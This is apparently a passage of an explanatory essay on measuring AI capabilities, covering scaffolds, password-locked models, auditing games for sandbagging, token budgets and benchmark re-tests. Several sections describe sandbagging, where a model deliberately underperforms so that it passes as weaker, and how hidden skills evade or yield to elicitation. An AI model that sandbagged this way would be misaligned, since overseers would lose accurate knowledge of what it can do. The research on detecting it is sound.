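This theory relies on several assumptions that do not always hold in a real evaluation. The proof that passing sets a lower bound requires the evaluator to try every input, which is impossible with ordinary language. The model must carry no memory from one question to the next. It must also give the same reply to the same input, unless the evaluator can control its randomness. If a model that confuses two inputs replies at random, its probability of passing on both is at most 1/4, or at most 1/4^*m* if the evaluator tries each input *m* times. A real model may also tell two inputs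 apart only some of the time, which the theory does not cover.

The most serious restriction is that a system can tell inputs apart without being able to do anything with them. A program that only copies its input passes the echo test perfectly. Mahran acknowledges that any system able to copy its prompt counts as at least as sharp as its evaluator, whatever it understands. Most language models can copy their prompts, so the theory offers little help in deciding whether a model that gets a mathematics problem wrong could have solved it. The result about perfect imitation still matters for capability tests, but Mahran proves only that a suitable imitation exists. A particular model may be unable to produce it or have no tendency to.

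### Revealing a capability or adding one

The comparison with the mechanism is weakest here because a scaffold can do part of a model's work, while a CT scanner cannot add letters to bronze. When the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, it may have revealed an ability the model already had, supplied one it lacked, or done some of both.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the limit of what a system could do in principle, given its information and available actions, from what it achieves within a given budget. More reasoning, searching or computation can only bring the system's performance closer to that limit, while new information or a new tool can raise the limit itself.

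Liu illustrates this with a problem that amounts to two coin tosses. The right answer is "yes" if they differ and "no" if they match, but the system sees only one of them. However long it reasons, it will be right half the time. If it sees both, it can always be right. The same product feature, such as search, can fall on either side of Liu's distinction. Sorting through documents the system already has helps it use that information, while fetching a missing fact gives it new information.

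The answer also depends on what the evaluator is testing. Mahran describes two natural choices. One is the bare model, for which a prompt, a scaffold or a tool's output is just another input. The other is the whole deployed system, so changing the prompt or adding a tool produces a different system.

A model may be unable to multiply two twelve-digit numbers reliably on its own but able to do it with a calculator. The calculator gives the whole system the ability to multiply without changing the model's weights. The test also shows that the model can operate a calculator, which may have been a latent capability. For a decision about release, that finding may matter more, since any user can supply a calculator. An evaluator who wants to know what the model learned in training would instead care that it cannot multiply reliably alone.

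Prompts raise the same difficulty. *GPT 3*, Gwern's record of experiments with that model, argues that a tester should ask whether any prompt works, not whether a given prompt does. This standard is too generous if taken literally, because a prompt that contains the answer will nearly always work. *GPT 3* also notes that the longer a prompt gets, the more it resembles training. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from its prompt.

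Evaluators could record which hints, plans and partial solutions came from the scaffold, much as epigraphers use square brackets to mark text they have restored. They could also run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the success. If it fails, the stronger model must be contributing something.

### Deciding without proof of absence

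Liu does offer an upper limit on capability, for a fixed and finite set of tasks and possible answers. The strategies a system has already shown form an inner bound on what it can do. The evaluator then finds the best score the system can reach under each of many scoring rules. Any strategy that would beat one of those scores is out of reach, which gives an outer bound. When the two bounds nearly meet, the evaluator can predict how well the system would do under a new rule.

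The mathematics is still subject to the lower-bound argument, because the evaluator has to know that each result is close to the best the system could achieve, and under-elicitation puts that in doubt. The method is also impractical. For a test with only ten questions and four possible answers to each, Liu's formula gives about 10⁷⁰ as the number of scoring rules that is enough to guarantee bounds accurate to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

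People deciding whether to release a model may not need such a bound. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. If a skilled team with these advantages fails, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too.

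That is a reasonable argument, but it depends on who the attackers are and what they can access. If a company publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can train the model further too. They may also keep trying for years, using scaffolds invented after the evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a well-resourced state, and in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing capabilities or important kinds of attack. They also limit the argument to misuse by people. An AI system acting on its own might use its abilities better than any evaluator had.

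A safety margin can cover some of the remaining error. Suppose a model would become dangerous if it could complete half the tasks in some test. Evaluators could treat a score of 20% as a warning, which would catch a dangerous model even if they had measured only two fifths of its real ability. That margin would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo, which first scored 5% and then fourteen times as much with the new scaffold. Evaluators who have already worked hard on elicitation can expect smaller increases, but to choose a margin they need to know how much later re-tests have typically added.

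Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of a related kind of margin in some company policies, where evaluators watch for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or both may appear together. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once, leaving evaluators without a warning.

Evaluators who rely on any margin assume that the measured score is wrong by a limited amount. This is plausible when the errors come from clumsy prompts or missing tools, since evaluators can study how large such errors usually are. It is much less plausible when a model deliberately performs badly, because it could score as far below its ability as it needs to in order to pass as a weaker model. Mahran therefore concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model is safe has to assume that the model is cooperating.

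## Experiments on models with a known hidden capability

Researchers can estimate *q*, the chance that a model with a capability will pass a test for it, by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model to show a skill only under a certain condition, such as a password in the prompt, and then try to recover the skill without the password. They know the model has the skill, so if they can't recover it, the method has failed. A CT scanner could be tested the same way, by engraving a known text on a bronze plate, burying it in artificial crust and counting how many letters a reader recovers.

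### Locking a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) started with open Deepseek and Mistral models of about seven billion weights. They trained each one to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and like a much weaker model when it did not. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has about one billion weights. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

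They did this for four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining what is wrong with a piece of code (3,726), and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (15,439). They used different problems for locking the models, elicitation and scoring, so a model could not do well by remembering answers.

Testing a locked model with and without its password shows how much performance is hidden, so researchers can calculate the share that a method recovers. Suppose the model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it. A method that raises the score to 40% without using the password has recovered (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 75%, of the hidden performance.

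### Worked examples

The most effective method was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. On the tasks that call for a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries only two bits of information, whereas a worked solution shows the model how to do the whole task.

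The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. GPT-4 wrote the high-quality ones for code and mathematics. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Even the reference answers for the code-explanation task fell short, probably because the hidden skill exceeded them. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that may be better than its testers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had elicited dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions people can draw from such a test.

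Training on demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics also unlocked the others. When a model had locks on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. Transfer between subjects was less consistent on MMLU. Still, an evaluator who can write good solutions only to easier problems may learn something about the model's ability to solve harder ones.

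### Rewards instead of examples

When nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. In each round of the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model attempted 640 problems once each, and they trained it on the best 64 answers. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 graded attempts, the model had recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. Fine-tuning had often needed only one demonstration.

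Reinforcement learning did much worse on mathematics. The locked models were imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that they rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will produce about 32 correct answers in a round of 640. If it succeeds on one attempt in a thousand, about 53% of rounds will contain no correct answers (0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.53), and the 64 top-ranked answers in those rounds will all be wrong.

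Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped reinforcement learning get started. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combines the two methods in a harder setting, where the supervisor cannot fully check the answers. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and researchers often use locked models as stand-ins for it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the model with the hidden skill was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The combination reliably recovered hidden performance in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. This partly answers the worry about demonstrations from weaker models, since a supervisor does not always have to be as skilled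 as the model it is training.

### When the evaluator does not know the answer

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they were unlocking had a hidden skill. An evaluator usually doesn't know whether a real model has one, and so must find any hidden skills without reporting ones that aren't there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two with locked skills and three without. A second team had to work out which were which, and could compare them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew had no lock.

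In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They judged only the model called Cedar fit for release, although it had locked skills on most of the tests.

Much of the confusion came from prompting. The team put worked examples in the prompt and also tried sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, which they did not expect to help a model with no hidden capability. The lock on Oak, the other locked model, hid 13 points of its score on a set of hacking challenges, and prompting raised that score by 8. But many prompts helped the unlocked models at least as much as they helped Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts. The team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

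Other results for prompting are mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues report that examples in the prompt are sometimes not enough to recover the hidden capability on MMLU. That was an unusually severe test, because they had trained those models to answer badly even after seeing a correct example. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses another low-effort technique, in which the evaluator supplies the start of the model's answer. This partly recovers a locked skill without demonstrations or training. The paper never uses the password during elicitation, since an evaluator who had the password would not need to elicit anything.

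The second team mistakenly put the probability that a model called Yew was hiding something at 95%, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which the team knew well, but it had been padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a bigger model. The mistake came from this padding rather than from a lock.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned most of the models on a single solution written by Claude Opus 4, making many passes over it and keeping the version that scored highest. This revealed Cedar's hidden capability and made them less suspicious of one of the unlocked models. But they had no time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, and they judged only two of the five models correctly. The method also worked on Oak when they tried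 it afterwards.

According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues also found earlier in 2025 that locked skills could be recovered with a few training examples, or by training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried the second method, no model improved and most scores fell. They note that earlier researchers often used training examples much closer to the test questions. That would make success more likely, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the training had revealed a skill or taught it.

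### A control for taught skills

Giving the same training to a model that never had the capability can help show whether the training taught the skill or uncovered it. If that model improves as much as the locked model, the training probably taught the skill. If it hardly improves while the locked model recovers, the locked model probably had the skill already. The unlocked models in Taylor and colleagues' game served as this kind of control.

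| Model and test | Hidden by the lock | Gain from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, hacking challenges | 13 points | about 35 points |
| Oak, reasoning questions | nothing | 7 points |
| Baobab (no lock), science questions | nothing | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no lock), reasoning questions | nothing | 10 points |

Oak gained 35 points, but its lock was hiding only 13, so the lock can account for at most 13 points of the gain. The rest may be skill that Oak learned from the demonstration, or ability that it did not show even with the password. Keeping whichever version scored highest on the test also inflates all the gains a little. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to a hidden capability would have badly overestimated that capability.

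The unlocked models are an imperfect control because a model without a lock may still have the hidden capability. Baobab's 10 points could be ordinary under-elicitation. A strict control would be a model that certainly lacks the skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment contains something close to one. Before they used Pythia-1B as the weak model, they trained it to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, about 380 of them for code. It remained weak, whereas the locked models often needed only one demonstration. But Pythia-1B is also much smaller, so it may learn less from each example. A model of the same size and design, trained from scratch without the skill, would be a fairer comparison.

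Tic-tac-toe is the clearest example of a taught result. After a single demonstration, most models, locked or not, scored nearly 100% against a perfect opponent. The opponent always replied in the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen. Varying the opponent's replies would have shown whether any of the models had learned to play.

### Counting the information

The idea that a hidden skill needs little training and a new one needs a lot can be made more precise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure training in bits instead of examples. If a model gives the right answer a probability *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. A random guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a certain answer costs nothing. They add up the cost of every training answer, each measured just before the model learns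 from it, and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the *i*th training answer and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The difference is how much useful information the model gained from training.

Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits an answer, and after 100 examples both need only 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 after a single example. Its answers take 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 leaves 1.8 bits absorbed from the examples. The second improves steadily, at an average of 1.1 bits an answer, so it has absorbed 110 − 20 = 90 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the difference in bits absorbed suggests that the first model already had the skill, while the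 second had to learn it.

*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits of information, in many cases from a single example, can unlock a large share of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only 400 bytes, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

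However, a small number of bits does not prove that the model already had the capability. In tic-tac-toe, the player who starts makes at most five moves, choosing from 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 free squares. That gives 945 possible sequences, so fewer than 10 bits can identify the right one. A model can learn to pass such a narrow test from almost no information. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may improve quickly at the start of training because it is learning the format of the answers rather than acquiring the capability.

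Knowing the type of training is also not enough to tell whether it revealed a capability or created one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

Evaluators therefore have to decide how much training is fair, and there is no agreed standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, where they wanted to track how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. They considered testing for this directly, but heavy fine-tuning on the test's own kind of task might give the model many new capabilities and so overstate what it could already do, while too little might miss capabilities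 it already had. With a very different type of model, it might not even be clear which kinds of elicitation were legitimate. Partly for this reason, they preferred a measure they could calculate from the model's design before training. Most capabilities cannot be calculated this way, so evaluators can only report how much training the model received and how much the same training improved a control.

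### How artificial locks differ from natural ones

These experiments test a method on skills that someone hid on purpose. A skill that arose in ordinary training and that no test has yet revealed may be easier or harder to recover.

Hidden capabilities could be harder to unlock in practice than in these experiments, for several reasons. One is that Greenblatt and colleagues usually added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and such changes may be superficial. They checked this with small models that had to apply simple functions to four numbers. Some learned the task before being locked, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, although the total was still small.

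Some locks also weakened without any useful instruction. On two of the four main tasks, a little training on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score. Taylor and colleagues got a similar effect by adding random noise to the weights. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% where a lock was hiding a capability and 4% where it was not. The models cannot have learned anything about a task from random noise, though picking the best of several noise levels will produce some gains by chance.

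Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained the model to be especially good at a skill before hiding it, which may have made the skill easier to recover than one the model had picked up incidentally. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage, because the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one and its answers included some successes to reinforce. A real model with an unexpressed skill might never produce a first success.

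Prompts failed on Cedar, but this is weak evidence that they would fail on an ordinary model. A password-locked model has been trained to perform badly without the password, whereas nobody has trained an ordinary model to ignore a good prompt. GPT-3, for example, began to reject nonsense questions once the prompt included permission to do so.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that the skills hidden in earlier locked models are so easy to recover that success on them is poor evidence that a method will work on more capable models. The number of models is also small. One demonstration worked on all four locked models in Taylor and colleagues' practice round and final game, but a method that worked only 47% of the time would still succeed on all four about one time in twenty. So even for locked models like these,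 *q* could be anywhere from about 47% to 100%. The two models in the final game were also both versions of the same Llama model.

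## Re-tests of unchanged models with new prompts, tools and budgets

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Both tests used the same weights. Nobody had hidden a skill in them beforehand, as researchers do with password-locked models, so the gap is more direct evidence about ordinary under-elicitation than results from those models.

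The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed the games so that players have to work out the rules for themselves. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves at each step, with no instructions and no stated goal. The score depends on how few moves it needs. For each level, the foundation calculated the median number of moves among members of the public who finished it. A model gets 100% only if it finishes every level of every game in no more moves than that level's median.

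ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups with results from an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal software. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The model gets no explanation of the games in either setup.

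| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference in the standard setup, where low effort did worse than none, but it hardly mattered in the adapted setup. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be luck, but luck doesn't plausibly explain gaps of more than 35 points in every row.

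The higher scores were also cheaper. At maximum effort, the standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapted run about $17,000, because a model that remembers its reasoning does not have to work out the game again before every move. (ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more than that.)

The low scores did not reflect a capability that the model had. But the standard setup also tests whether a model can decide what to write down for its own later use, so the low scores are not just the result of a flaw in the test. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general, human-like abilities should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions they played under.

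The setup can change which model looks better. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, about 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. The gap between one company's adapted score and another's standard score therefore mostly reflects differences in software.

### How one model went from 13% to 95%

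The dispute over these settings began in July 2026 with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The scores puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders describe what they found in the records of the model's play.

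After each move, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest messages. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

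OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells access to the model and recommends these settings to customers. But its explanation is specific, and ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support it. ARC Prize at first defended the official scores, replying that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That aim is reasonable, but using identical software is not equally fair to all models if some of them learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning. Since GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score, labelled separately.

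GPT-5.6 Sol performed much better when Zeng and colleagues ran it with a scaffold called Schema. They had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, the model scored 95.35% on the public games.

Part of that gain may come from how they ran the test. They ran every game at the second-highest level of effort, then reran those that scored below 80 at the highest level and kept the better of the two results, which can raise the average by chance alone. Scaffold designers can also study the public games as much as they like. Neither could plausibly account for most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

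It is harder to say how much of the 95% is due to the model. Preserving a model's reasoning only gives it back what it had already produced, but Schema also gives it a way to run programs and a method for investigating the games, neither of which the human players had. ARC Prize makes this point about another scaffold with a code tool, treating its results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. So 38% is the better estimate of how well GPT-5.6 Sol plays without such help, while 95% is the better estimate of what someone with access to it could achieve.

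### Larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how scores change when the token budget grows but the weights and tasks stay the same. On its suite of narrow hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. On a public set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by about 25%.

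The curve has a simple shape. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, as AISI explains, so the success rate is roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain from one doubling. If *b* is 5 points, a model that solves 40% of the tasks needs four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens, to reach 60%. Reaching 80% takes 256 times the original budget, so further gains soon become too expensive even if each doubling keeps adding 5 points.

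AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested. AISI expects that scores would have kept rising with larger budgets.

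The line has to flatten eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to locate the plateaus precisely. On some tests the plateau comes early. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, all the models levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Extra computation helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and made little difference where feedback was missing or late.

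A low score seems most worth re-testing with a larger budget when the model could have used more tokens. A model that failed at a programming task after a million tokens may well have run out of budget, but one that gave a poor medical answer probably had all the tokens it could use.

The Decoder also reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows as a power of the time a human expert needs, across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Each doubling of the expert's time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by the same factor. This may explain the straight line, because if a test contains about as many two-hour tasks as one-hour tasks, and as many four-hour tasks as two-hour ones, each doubling of the budget will bring a similar number of new tasks within reach.

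Evaluators sometimes keep a budget low on purpose. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a hacking task they can manage. The limit makes it possible to compare models, because without it the latest ones solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate the estimate. AISI says that the limit and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

### One sentence in a prompt

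The best-known early gain from re-testing came from adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. The irrelevant phrases they tried, such as "Abrakadabra!", did not help. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the steps. It had been failing because it answered without working through them first.

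In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed gains of this kind from tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and further training that takes little computation. To compare the techniques, they expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. This increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for a few. These figures apply to the benchmarks on which researchers tested each technique, which often suited it. Further training changes a model's weights, so that part of the survey does not concern unchanged models.

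Since then, developers have trained many of these techniques into the models. Leading models now reason at length before answering without being asked, so the 2022 sentence usually adds little. A gain measured on an old model therefore cannot simply be added to a new model's score. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that new kinds of under-elicitation have replaced the old ones. A model that depends on long private reasoning can lose much of its ability when the test software deletes that reasoning.

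Reasoning at length can also lower a score. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) examines a report that GPT-6 Astra had made a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, six times better at mathematics by editing 0.016% of its weights. Qwen's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

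The starting score came from a test with the model's long "thinking" mode on. Qwen's developers ship the model with that mode off. In an independent re-run with it off and the same token budget, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. The edit had therefore mostly stopped a loop that the tester could have avoided by changing one setting. When GPT-6 Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

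### Many attempts at the same problem

Giving a model more attempts also changes its score without changing its weights. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is called pass@*k*. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts each, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

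Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first on 30% of its attempts and the second on 2%, while the trained version solves the first on 95% and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained version 47.5%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model has a 98% chance of solving the second at least once, and its average rises to 99%, while the trained version's average cannot exceed 50%.

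Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve. If they are right, base models have large latent capabilities that a single-attempt test cannot reveal.

Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Answers in the American competition AIME, one of the tests Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the probability of getting one right at least once in 1,024 random guesses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand and usually found at least one valid solution. The successes were therefore not all guesses, but the check covered only a few problems.

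Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more widely in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed. But another language model graded the reasoning, and grading errors may have affected the comparison.

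Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed on different grounds. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model on a wide variety of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and sometimes small on tasks it already did well.

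These findings are compatible if short training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while long and varied training can also create new ones. Either way, the base models could do more than their single-attempt scores indicated, although in mathematics part of the difference was luck. People can use the extra ability only if they can recognise the right attempt. A hacker can see that an attack has worked, and a proof checker can pick out a valid proof, but a patient given two hundred different diagnoses cannot tell which one is right.

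### New tasks, old models

METR re-tested 14 models in January 2026, and some of its estimates of their time horizons rose while others fell. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, correcting or removing some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. At the same time, it moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

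| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had become better or worse. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the new tasks and chance, and only slightly to the new software. The uncertainty is so large that all but one of the new estimates in the table fall within the old confidence intervals. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

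The revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made progress appear faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the old and new horizons are slightly different quantities.

To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Both models succeeded significantly more often with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon with Inspect, 164 minutes compared with 122, but that difference could be chance. The differences almost disappeared when METR repeated the comparison on the new tasks with three of the models. Changing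 the scaffold had a small and inconsistent effect here, unlike on ARC-AGI-3. Neither of METR's systems had a fault as serious as deleting the model's reasoning, so a better system had less lost performance to recover.

### The same record with different statistics

Two months later, METR lowered some estimates without running the models again, because it had found a mistake in its calculations. Fixing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake and tests several other modelling choices.

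METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, its formula is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. β controls how steeply the chance falls. METR's old calculation penalised large values of β, so the fitted curves were too shallow.

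For a strong model, a shallow curve means a longer horizon. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 9 hours if the slope, β, is 1, and at about 16 hours if β is 0.6. METR had few tasks that long, and none over 30 hours, so the slope largely determined the estimates for the best models.

The same feature can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes and recalculated, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the formula could then fit a steeper curve.

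METR also recalculated the horizons without publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other machine-learning tasks. METR therefore thinks the high scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

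Errors in the task lengths may inflate the estimates further. METR timed people on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it thinks its estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high than too low. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried reduced the horizons of recent models, but the results generally stayed within the published confidence intervals.

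### Remembered answers and unreliable ones

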